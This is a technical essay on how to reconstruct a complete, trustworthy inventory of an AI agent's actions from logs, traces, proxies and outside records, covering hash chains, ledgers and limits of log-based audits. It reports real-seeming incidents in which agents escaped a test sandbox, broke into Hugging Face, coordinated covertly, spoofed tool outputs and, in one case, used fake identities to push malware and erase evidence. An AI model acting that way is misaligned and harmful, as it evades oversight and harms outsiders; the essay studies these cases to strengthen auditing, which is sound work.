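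Rules can also miss an effect that the collector could have recorded. Bühler and colleagues tested a second set-up, which raises alerts when an agent does something forbidden. They planted malicious scripts in the agent's instructions. The agent ran the scripts in 18 of 25 sessions, and the rules detected 14 of these. All four misses involved a script that added an address to the project's git settings. The change was inside a directory the agent was allowed to write to, so no rule applied to it. Comparing all the files before and after, including git's own, would have revealed the change.

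*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the records that harnesses keep, controlled the routes out by giving 84 sessions a network whose only exit was a recording proxy. No outside connection bypassed the proxy in any session. The study also addressed the second condition, because a process that the harness couldn't control wrote the proxy's record to a database. In general, a collector needs to run either with permissions that the agent lacks or on another machine.

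The third condition applies to storage as well as tracing. A collector can lose events when its buffer fills, and records can also be lost later, when programs write them to a shared file. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this second kind of loss in a system that checks an agent's commands and keeps a ledger of every decision and execution. The ledger was complete when one program wrote at a time, but 9.66% of the records were lost with two writing at once, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. The tests also left 12 damaged lines, which the software that read the ledger skipped without a warning.

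Jing stopped the losses by making each program lock the file, write its record in one piece and wait until the data reached the disk. No records went missing in five repetitions with up to eight writers, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. A harness that runs several subagents could lose records in the same way if they all append to one log. If each writer numbers its own records, an inventory program can find most of these losses by looking for gaps in the numbers.

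A storage system can acknowledge an upload without storing everything. In a large test of NovaFabric, a server reported success for 41,774 uploads but added nothing to its index, because the index database had no tables. The uploaded records survived, but a search of the index would have found no sessions.

The fourth condition prevents the operator from choosing the scope afterwards. Otherwise, an inventory that missed the test database could count as complete once the operator removed the database from the scope. The scope should specify the directories, services and period covered, and whether reads count. It should also specify how long after the session an effect such as the preview site can occur and still be included.

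### The ten effects and five kinds of record

The table combines the earlier comparisons of individual records. "Yes" means the record alone is enough to identify what the agent changed, disclosed or sent. "Partly" means the record shows a sign of the effect but omits something essential, such as what a script did or where a branch went.

The table is based on the same assumptions as the finished report, plus the assumption that the program compares files after every command. "Service records" are the build log, the cloud log and the supplier's list of orders.

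| Effect | File comparison | Tool-call log | System-call trace | Network proxy | Service records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Five source files edited | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| 2. Ignored settings file written | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| 3. Credentials read | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Temporary script created, run and deleted | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| 5. Test database changed | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
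| 6. Package downloaded | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7. Branch pushed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Remote build and preview site | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 9. Order created with the supplier | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 10. Email accepting the annual plan | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| **Identified** | **4 of 10** | **4 of 10** | **6 of 10** | **5 of 10** | **3 of 10** |
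| **Identified or partly visible** | **6 of 10** | **9 of 10** | **9 of 10** | **9 of 10** | **3 of 10** |

The proxy is rated "partly" for local changes because the model's requests for them and the results the harness sends back pass through it. However, it relies on what the harness reports about the disk.

Together, the five records identify all ten effects. The trace and the proxy identify nine between them, and the service records add the remote build. File comparison adds no more effects, but only it provides the line-by-line changes to the source files. With the harness's log alone, the company could identify four effects and would have to guess about five more.

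Eight of the ten effects can be identified from at least two records, so the inventory would still include them if any one collector failed. For example, if the agent had pushed over SSH, the proxy couldn't have read the branch name, but the build log would still contain it. The other two effects each depend on one source. Only the trace fully accounts for the temporary script, and only the service records contain the remote build. If the program searched the wrong cloud region, it would miss the remote build, completeness would fall to 90%, and no other record would reveal the omission.

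The 100% figure depends partly on the session being invented, which is why there is a list of all ten effects to measure against. In a real session, nobody has that list, and an operator can only estimate completeness from tests and from comparisons between records. The figure also counts every effect equally, although the developer would probably rather have the inventory miss the settings file than the annual plan.

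### Integrity is a separate property

A log can be unaltered and still be incomplete. Software that promises "tamper-evident" logs usually protects them with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash that depends on the entry before it. If eᵢ is the text of entry i and H is the hash function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

If someone changes entry 5, h₅ changes, and so does every hash after it. Digitally signing the latest hash adds protection, because someone without the signing key who recalculates the chain can't sign the result.

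The party that keeps the log usually also holds the key. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package for agents, points out that the owner of a hash chain can delete a day's entries, recalculate the later hashes and produce a log that passes every check. To detect this, the article describes having a witness outside the owner's control regularly store the entry count and the latest hash, which a rebuilt chain would no longer match.

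The witness can reveal only deletions made after it stored the entry count and hash, although the article presents it as the way to show that nothing is missing. If the harness never wrote an entry, neither the count nor the hash ever included it. *NovaFabric* claims only that its chain of sessions can expose the removal of a session that was once in it, not the absence of one that was never added. Its developer also acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check would detect.

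### The two-worlds argument

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that better rules for reading a log can't make up for entries that were never written. Nian and colleagues had asked whether a record is enough to judge a single action. Zhao extends their work to claims about many actions, such as "a person approved every email that the agent sent". A rule for checking such a claim returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao calls a rule sound if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones.

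Suppose an auditor has only the harness's log of the constructed session, and consider two possible histories:

- In world 1, the agent sent one email, and the developer had approved it.
- In world 2, the agent sent the same approved email and another that nobody had approved, and the harness left the unapproved one out of its log.

The log is identical in both worlds, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in world 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1. A sound rule therefore has to return "undecidable".

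In general, if it is always possible to add a violating action to the history without changing the records, no sound rule based only on those records can return "supported". Signatures, hash chains and outside witnesses of the log's entries don't help, because an omitted action affects none of them.

Showing that a claim is false takes less evidence, because one genuine violation is enough even if many other records are missing. In Zhao's example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. The agent's log and the firm's mail gateway, the server that all outgoing email passes through, both show that the agent sent one such email. The approval log, kept by a separate server, contains no approval for it. If the approval log is complete for that period, the email contradicts the firm's claim about the whole month.

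The same example includes a signed, hash-chained agent log that passes verification and contains three emails, while the gateway's log contains four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness didn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No approval exists for the fourth email, but Zhao's verdict on it is "undecidable", because the firm's claim covers only emails from the agent and nobody can tell who sent this one. The same problem arises when an agent uses a developer's cloud credentials. The paper recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each message.

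The records in this example are invented for teaching, and Zhao says the method hasn't yet been tested. The proof depends on the premise that an extra action could leave the records unchanged. That premise fails in a sandbox whose only exit is a recording gateway, because an unapproved email would leave an entry, so the verdict can be "supported". But somebody still has to establish that the gateway can't be bypassed, and the gateway's own log can't show this. Tests of the sandbox's restrictions before the session are better evidence.

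### What an independent record reveals

Zhao's model assumes that the party under audit may omit actions but never invents them. Dai and colleagues tested for both omitted and invented actions. They also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen had nothing like it, and the other three had an append-only log written by the framework's own software.

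A language model did this examination and had to cite the file and line for each judgement. A model from another company also found no framework that met the standard, and it agreed with the first model on 15 of the 16 judgements. Human annotators checked a sample of the judgements about other properties, but none about this one.

To test the value of a hash chain, the researchers added one to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it was designed to, because nobody changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

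Gaps also occurred without interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model requests more than one, the harness rejects the whole reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's records of 19 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. The harness never ran the rejected calls, so they had no effects of their own, but someone reading the records would not see that the model had tried to do something else.

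Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records from five harnesses with an independent ledger and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent, which seems to be unusual in this respect.

The ledger is a separate record of the same session, kept by a second writer outside the harness. It contains every message between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. A program then compares the harness's record with the ledger using fixed rules, with a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. Anything else found only in the ledger is an omission by the harness, and anything else found only in the harness's record is an addition or alteration.

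For comparison, the researchers asked language models and people to judge whether a record had been altered, without access to the ledger. Each altered record had a single change.

| Who or what checked the records | Altered records detected | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
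| Comparison with the ledger | 64 of 66 (97%) | 0 of 84 |

The difference is very large, though the comparison isn't exact because the bottom row comes from a later set of runs than the others. The program reported omissions in 15 of the 84 clean records, and these were real gaps left by SWE-agent. When the researchers compared clean records with the ledger of the wrong session, the program flagged every one, so it wasn't simply too lenient to flag anything.

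These results also show why an operator should fix the rules in advance. In an earlier test on 115 pairs of clean and altered records, the program detected 109 of the alterations. It wrongly flagged 37 clean records with the exemptions chosen beforehand. That number fell to one after the researchers added exemptions that suited the records they had already seen. For the result in the table, they committed the rules before any of those sessions ran.

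A ledger of messages alone would be easier to falsify. In 14 further runs, the researchers altered test results before they reached the model or the harness's record, so that a failed test appeared to have passed. The false result also entered the ledger of messages. The ledger of processes still contained the real test's exit status, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there had been a failure to hide. This is a good reason for an inventory to combine the proxy's record with a system-call trace.

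The method also depends on the operator keeping the ledger honestly. For the 84 later runs, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and each was identical to the ledger's copy. Operators whose provider doesn't keep copies couldn't make this check.

Even if the ledger and the harness's record agreed perfectly, that would not show that the inventory was complete. In the constructed session, both could contain the push, but neither would contain the remote build. The ledger also holds very little about some events. If the output of a session's last command never goes back to the model, the ledger contains only the command's exit status.

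### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as decisions about jobs or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or the product it is part of. An agent that upgrades a web shop's payment library probably wouldn't count, but the same agent might if a company used it to rank job applicants.

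Zhao criticizes Article 12 for requiring logs without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A harness that logs its own actions might therefore satisfy the article even if nobody outside could check that its log was complete. The paper suggests that official guidance should ask operators to name a second writer of records for every kind of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely.

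Technical standards may eventually supply some of the missing detail. A draft on agent authorization from an Internet Engineering Task Force working group requires audit records to be tamper-evident and lists seven fields they must include. As of September 2026, those fields included the action an agent requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the draft's minimum by recording that the agent in the constructed session had sent an email, without recording that it went to the supplier.

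## Actions taken beyond the instrumentation

Of the ten effects in the constructed session, only the remote build and its preview site are missing from every record on the developer's side. Such effects are common in ordinary work because programs run on schedules, on other machines and at the request of other people. An inventory can list them only if someone finds a record elsewhere and connects it to the session.

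An incident in July 2026 tested how well people can reconstruct what agents did beyond the instrumentation. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated, but agents got out and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The three accounts describe in unusual detail which records existed and how people pieced them together, although the agents weren't doing ordinary work.

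### Time, place and delegation

The collectors in a session cover a period W, a set of machines M and a set of actors A, usually the harness and the processes it starts. An effect that actor a brings about on machine m at time t is inside the instrumentation boundary only if

t ∈ W, m ∈ M and a ∈ A.

The remote build fails all three tests. It created its storage bucket after 16 minutes, when the session had already ended at 12 and a half. It ran on a remote machine, and the build service, not the harness, started it.

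Delayed effects are easy to overlook because the inventory often lists their cause. The report for the constructed session shows 61 lines added to `checkout.py`, but those lines won't charge a customer until the company releases the new version, perhaps weeks later. A scheduled job or a change to the build settings can also have no effect for days. AgentLoupe's labels can link a scheduled script to the agent that wrote it, but only if the tracer is still running when the script starts.

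An inventory program can't list an effect that hasn't happened yet, but it can list triggers the agent leaves behind. It can compare snapshots from before and after the session of the machine's scheduled jobs, startup files, build settings and git hooks (scripts that git runs at set moments, such as before a commit). Reading the stored schedule is more reliable than searching commands for scheduling tools, since SABER's rules misclassified listing scheduled jobs as adding one. The list of triggers will never be complete, because almost any source file may run later.

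OpenAI described a trigger of this kind in its technical report on the July incident. Agents had replaced an entry in the cache of an internal package server, so a later test could have loaded their version of a trusted software image. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any test had loaded their version. Checking for this requires records of later sessions, because the records of the session that made the change don't cover what happened afterward.

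The most familiar actions beyond the instrumentation are those that affect other machines. If an agent logs in to a server and runs a command there, the harness logs the command and the sandbox's tracer records a connection, but neither records what changed on the server. The instrumentation can also miss actions on the same computer when an agent works in a browser where the user is already logged in. The user started that browser, so it is outside the harness's process tree, and websites log its requests under the user's name. The browser's history lists the pages visited, but it mixes the agent's visits with the user's and normally omits what either typed into a form.

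With delegation, another person or agent carries out the action. A colleague may merge the agent's branch, or the supplier may act on the email. In the July incident, about 1,200 agents in separate test runs found that they could leave each other notes on the package server, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 runs and found that 9 of the agents had received assignments from it, directly or through others. An inventory of the coordinator's session would have listed folders created on a package server but missed much of the resulting work, which took place in other agents' sessions. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, and cite a report by the UK AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour in cyber tests.

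An inventory therefore needs a rule for how far to follow a chain of causes. A reasonable one is to follow automatic steps, such as a build that starts at every push, and stop where a person makes a decision. If the colleague merges the branch, the inventory can mention the merge but should list it under the colleague's name. Assignments between agents are harder to follow because they require a record of which agent read each message as well as which agent wrote it.

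### From the push to the preview site

The finished report for the constructed session attributes a storage bucket to build 318, and build 318 to the agent's push. The table shows the records that support these attributions and the value that connects each record to the next.

| Record | Entry | Connecting value |
|---|---|---|
| Network proxy | Push to branch "payments", ending at commit 9e1f0c | Commit 9e1f0c |
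| Build log | Build 318 of commit 9e1f0c, started by a push to "payments" | Build 318 |
| Cloud log | Bucket `shop-preview-318` created under the session name `build-318` | Bucket name |
| The bucket's access log, if switched on | Requests for the preview pages | None needed |

The program has to join the build log with the other records, because no other record contains both the commit and the build number. Without it, a reader would have only a push at +08:52 and a new bucket at +16:05. The bucket's name would suggest a preview of the shop but wouldn't show whose push led to it, since a colleague's push could have started the same kind of build a minute earlier.

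The commit identifier isn't always enough to attribute a build to the agent, because a colleague may later rerun the build of commit 9e1f0c or push the same commit to another branch. The program should also match the branch and the reason the build started, and count a manual rerun as the colleague's action even though it builds the agent's code.

A bucket also becomes a website only once it contains pages that outsiders can read. Since the cloud log omits page uploads by default, the program could request the preview's address itself and save the reply as direct evidence that the site was online at that moment. If the program also read the bucket's access log, it would have to exclude its own request from the agent's effects.

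The program must also wait long enough before reading the outside logs. In the example report, it reads them at +30:00, which would be too early if the build had spent an hour in a queue. If the build service reports whether builds of a commit are still waiting or running, the program can wait for them to finish, up to a limit, and print the status of any that haven't.

### What people could recover in July

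Hugging Face reported more than 17,000 recorded events in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, and didn't yet know which model had produced them. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of this second publication, which gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 groups over four and a half days.

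Hugging Face had to reconstruct all of these actions by matching logs from its own platform with logs from a sandbox that the agents had used as a base on a third party's infrastructure. It obtained some of the sandbox logs only while it was stopping the intrusion. The agents had encrypted many of the commands and files they sent, and Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of them. The count of 17,600 therefore covers only the actions it recovered, which are an unknown share of the total.

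OpenAI had a different part of the record. It gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts of agents' sessions and 1.2 million entries from the package server, many of them fragments of larger files. The transcripts included the agents' reasoning, but the investigators describe several gaps:

- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.
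- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the session, often because the agent's container had been reset, and an unknown number ended early.
- Agents also communicated through other parts of the package server and through outside services, which the 1.2 million entries didn't cover.
- The investigators saw only one transcript, and no message board entries, from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a new package server.

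To estimate how complete the transcripts were, they drew a random sample of 100 messages from the server and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This is a good use of a second record, but a sample of 100 is small. If 92 of the messages had a match, for example, the true share could plausibly be from 85% to 96%. The test also doesn't cover activity outside the board.

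The accounts differ on what happened to the early messages. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI attested that the switch on 6 July erased them. OpenAI's report states that responders preserved the old server's storage on 5 July, and it quotes a message from 12 May. Both could be right if the new server started empty and the old data remained elsewhere. In that case, at least some of the messages survived, but the outside investigators didn't have them.

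A second disagreement is about whether the transcripts are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had made a tool call appear to do something it hadn't. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. An inventory program that relied on these transcripts would have listed commands that never ran. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding unless the two refer to different logs.

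Both Hugging Face and the METR investigators relied on language models to read their records, which makes their findings less reproducible than a deterministic inventory. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. Wijk and colleagues were less satisfied, as one of their analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search that found the 96 altered transcripts missed at least one, from the agent that had started the message board. By contrast, OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts with a fixed text search for the board's address, which anyone with the same data could repeat.

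The records also led to different conclusions about why the agents attacked, a question that a list of actions couldn't have settled. Hugging Face, which had the actions but not the reasoning behind them, inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning and concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked.

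### Eleven days to attribution

The two companies connected their investigations 11 days after the first action that Hugging Face recovered and four days after its public disclosure, according to their own accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to a test whose agents are using the package server as a message board. They let the test continue. |
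| 5 July | After the server fails, another alert leads responders to unauthorized changes, and they take it offline. |
| 9–13 July | The agents carry out the actions that Hugging Face later recovers. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data. |
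| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detects unusual requests from accounts linked to the package server. |
| 20 July | The companies find the same credentials in both investigations. |

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company, and reported them to Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation.

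The credentials thus served as an unplanned correlation identifier. AWS-style session names would have been little help, because the agents were using other people's credentials. Both companies held matching records before 20 July, but nobody had a reason to compare them. The delay also wasn't due to a lack of alerts. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

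### Closing the network

The most direct solution is to prevent effects outside the boundary. After the incident, OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing connections from the affected research environment and removed the package server from it. Under its new rules, high-risk work can connect only to a service that supplies cached web content, and only when a specific workflow needs it.

Without network access, the agent in the constructed session couldn't have downloaded the package, pushed the branch, created the order or sent the email, and there would have been no preview site. It could still have drafted the email for the developer to send, and it could have edited the code if someone had installed the new library beforehand. The harness would still need a connection to the model unless the model ran locally.

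Closing the network can also make a task impossible without anyone noticing. In one training run in May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It spent a long time looking for another way, then tried to reach the internet through the package server. Operators who close the network should therefore check which tasks depend on it.

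A network can also have indirect exits. The workloads in the July incident had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service that had it.

### Recording every exit

An operator can instead allow connections but require each one to pass through a collector. The package, the push, the order and the email all remain possible, provided the agent uses methods that the collector can read. The agent in the constructed session would have to push over HTTPS instead of SSH and send email through a web-based service, which is a minor change. The requirement would be much more burdensome for an agent that administers 50 servers, because each server would need its own collector. The operator would also have to keep such an agent out of the developer's browser or install a collector there.

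A record is of little use if it doesn't identify the session or if nobody reads it, as the package server shows. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the server, so the account name didn't distinguish one agent from another. The part of the cache that agents used as their main message board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. After an initial inspection, Wijk and colleagues judged that less than 5% of the non-message entries looked like normal package server use. A daily count of new entries per session might have revealed the abnormal use much earlier, without anyone interpreting the messages.

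### Getting records from the other party

When an agent's action affects someone else's system, the owner of that system often has the best record of it. For routine work, a company can agree on access in advance, for example by requiring its suppliers to provide order logs that include request IDs. However, this limits the agent to services that agree. The supplier in the constructed session might be too small to offer such a log, in which case the company would have to choose between a complete inventory and its preferred supplier.

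Without an agreement, access to another party's data depends on its goodwill, and that party has to protect its own customers and secrets. The METR investigation was unusually well supported, but it took three people six days over three visits to OpenAI's offices, and about $400,000 worth of model use, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

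A delayed request for logs can be pointless, because many services delete old ones. In the 2026 incident involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access happened on 18 June and was discovered in August. Notification followed on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access. A party that kept its logs for only 30 days would have deleted the entries for 18 June before anyone knew to ask for them.

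### Stating what nobody observed

Whatever the operator does, some effects will remain out of reach, and the inventory should state where they could be. The coverage lines in the example report mention only the delivery of the email. A fuller statement for the same session might read:

```
NOT OBSERVED
Build machine      programs run by build 318
shop-preview-318   page uploads (data events off), visits
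Supplier           account changes other than new orders
Mail service       delivery, replies
Model provider     storage and use of the 18.3 MB sent
After +30:00       all effects outside the sandbox

TRIGGERS LEFT BEHIND
Branch "payments"  each push starts a build
Scheduled jobs     no change
Git hooks          no change
```

Fixed code can produce most of this. Let D be the set of pairs of a destination and a kind of event that could follow from what the session sent there. Let L be the pairs for which the program has read a record covering the period. The program then prints

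U = D − L.

It needs pairs because a destination may be only partly covered, as the storage bucket is here. Someone has to write the table that lists which events could follow at each kind of destination, and anything missing from the table will also be missing from the statement.

Listing a warning for every website an agent contacts does not restrict the agent, but the list takes time to read. An agent that contacts 40 websites would produce 40 lines, most of them about harmless contacts, and a developer who sees the same warning about the model provider every day will soon skip it. The program can shorten the list by grouping destinations that only supplied downloads, and it can put those that received an order, a message or code first. Grouping is risky, however, because a download request can also send data out.

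The statement also covers only the routes the operator knows about. If OpenAI had generated one from the intended network settings of the July tests, it would have listed no outside destinations. To correct it, OpenAI would have needed to include the package server's own outgoing requests.

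## What a record of a sent message does not say

The inventory contains every word of the email in the constructed session, but the words alone don't determine whether the company has bought anything. Fixed rules can sort messages by recipient, attachment or exact wording. Deciding whether a message makes a promise or misleads its reader requires interpretation, and using a language model for this makes that part of the report less predictable.

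### What the record contains

A mail server can record this much about the email (the entry is invented):

```
time         14:11:20
from         dev@shop.example
to           sales@supplier.example
in reply to  "Plans for next year", 3 earlier messages
text         we will take the annual plan
attachments  none
status       accepted for delivery
```

The server can also store a hash of each attachment. In Zhao's example email policy, a person approves a particular recipient and attachment hash, so an auditor can check that the file sent was the file approved. But the auditor can't tell from the hash and the approval what the file contains or what the person understood when giving approval.

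### One sentence, several acts

Suppose every field in the entry is correct. What the email does still depends on facts that aren't in it.

| Circumstances | What the email does |
|---|---|
| The supplier offered the annual plan yesterday, and the developer is allowed to buy it | Accepts the offer |
| The company signed up for the annual plan last month | Repeats an existing agreement |
| The supplier has made no offer | States an intention, or makes an offer of its own |
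| The company chose the monthly plan, and the agent misread a note | Names the wrong plan, though the supplier may rely on it |
| The address belongs to a different supplier | Confuses a stranger |

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished what a person says from what the person does in saying it, and called the second the utterance's illocutionary force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates this with "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. The act can also fail. Someone without the authority to name a ship doesn't name it by saying the words, and someone who offers a bet hasn't made one until the other side accepts.

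Both conditions matter for the email. The developer's authority to buy a plan depends on company policy, which the mail server doesn't hold, and the supplier may respond days after the session. Speakers can also withdraw some acts later, and the recipient of a promise can release the person who made it, so even a correct account of the company's commitments may soon be out of date.

As with the text of a command, the record of a sent message is not enough for a rule to determine which situation in the table applies. Adding the earlier messages rules out some possibilities, so an inventory should print or link to the messages an email replies to.

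### Two Canadian cases

Courts also consider more than the text of a message. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

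In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal decision from British Columbia, Rivers (2024) rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. A screenshot established what the chatbot said, but Rivers couldn't have made either finding from the screenshot alone.

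The case is therefore weak evidence that an agent's email can commit a company to an annual plan, though it does show that a company can't disown a message merely because software wrote it. Sookman (2024), in the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the case an incremental development of law that previously dealt with pre-programmed tools.

A dispute about flax is closer to the annual plan, although a person sent the message. A grain buyer texted a farming company a photo of a contract with the words "please confirm flax contract", and the company's agent replied with a thumbs-up emoji, but the flax never came. According to the summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2025), the trial judge held that the emoji was a binding signature because the two parties had earlier made contracts with replies such as "yup" and "looks good".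 The farming company had to pay more than $82,000. The appeal judges all found that the parties had agreed on the terms but split on whether the emoji counted as a signature, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

An inventory of the farming company's messages could have correctly listed the emoji, when it was sent and who received it, but a reader would still have needed the earlier texts to recognize a sale.

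### What fixed rules can decide

Rules work well for questions about a message's fields or about whether its text matches another text. The table applies four such rules to the email.

| Rule | Result for the email | An example of what the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Is the recipient outside the company? | Yes | An outsider on an internal mailing list |
| Is there an attachment? | No | Confidential text in the body of a message |
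| Does the text contain an amount above 1,000 euros? | No | The price of the annual plan, which the email doesn't mention |
| Is the text identical to an approved one? | No | An approved text sent in the wrong conversation |

The third result is the most misleading, because the email may be the most expensive thing the agent did. A program could look up the price of the annual plan only if someone had already written a rule connecting those words to a price list.

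Rules based on phrases aren't much better at finding promises. A search for "we will" would catch the email but also "we will look into it", and would miss "annual works for us". According to Zhao, log fields can't settle whether an agent has followed a rule about what a message says, such as one that it "discloses no identifying information".

Disclosure is partly an exception, because a program can search outgoing text for a known secret. The search will miss the secret if the agent has reworded or reformatted it. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), a study of whether language models share private information appropriately, therefore combines a search for the exact value with a model's reading of the conversation, and a person decides when the two disagree. An inventory could print the search result as a record and keep the model's assessment separate.

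### Messages that mislead together

Reading each message correctly may still not be enough. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a hacking challenge. The agents had internet access, and the model providers' misuse filters were switched off. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

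Willison (2026) reproduces part of the exchange from AISI's technical report. The agent used one account to propose the code and describe it as ready to merge. When another user publicly warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it from the same account. The agent then used a second account to claim it had reviewed the code and found no malware, and replied from the first to thank the second for "the independent verification".

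A log could contain all these messages with the correct account, time and text without showing the deception, which lay mainly in the relation between them. The maintainer was supposed to think that two people agreed. The time stamps wouldn't have revealed this either, because the agent, according to AISI's summary of its reasoning, planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own denial so that the two would look unconnected.

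Fixed code could have connected the two accounts by using the harness's log. The project's page showed two accounts, but the log would place both in one session, and an inventory could print "this session posted in one discussion under two accounts". That line would not establish whether the posting was improper, because a developer might reasonably have an agent comment from a personal account and then post test results from a company's bot account.

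The inventory would also have to keep every version of the messages and code. The Record reported that after the warning, the agent rewrote its code history to remove evidence and called the malicious content an accident. A program that read the project's page only at the end would have listed the cleaned-up version.

The records indicate that one agent posed as two people, but even investigators who had the agent's reasoning aren't yet sure what it thought it was doing to the maintainer. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the situation was fictional. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* notes that AISI also couldn't establish whether the recipients opened the five file transfers the agent sent under invented names.

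### Letting a model add labels

A company could have a language model read each outgoing message and add a label, such as "accepts an offer" or "puts pressure on the recipient". A developer skimming the inventory would then be more likely to stop at the annual plan.

But the labelled report would no longer be a deterministic inventory, because a model may give different answers to the same question. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design for controlling which documents a model can disclose, notes that models' judgements about proper disclosure change with small variations. An operator could make labels more repeatable by fixing the model, its settings and its instructions, as long as the model stays available, but there would still be no written rule to check. The text being labelled could also influence the model. In the maintainer case, the agent hid instructions to other coding agents in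 a public bug report.

The best compromise is to quote the message in full and keep the label visibly apart from the records:

```
+11:20  Email to sales@supplier.example                [proxy]
        Outside company: yes.  Approved text: no match
        Text: "we will take the annual plan"
   ---- MODEL'S OPINION, NOT A RECORD ----
        Accepts an offer
        Model and version, instructions 7, read whole thread
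```

If the program deletes everything below the dashed line, the remaining entry must be the same as it would have been without the model. So the program can't use the label to choose which messages to include or how much of each to quote. It should store the label with the session, since a later run may produce a different label.

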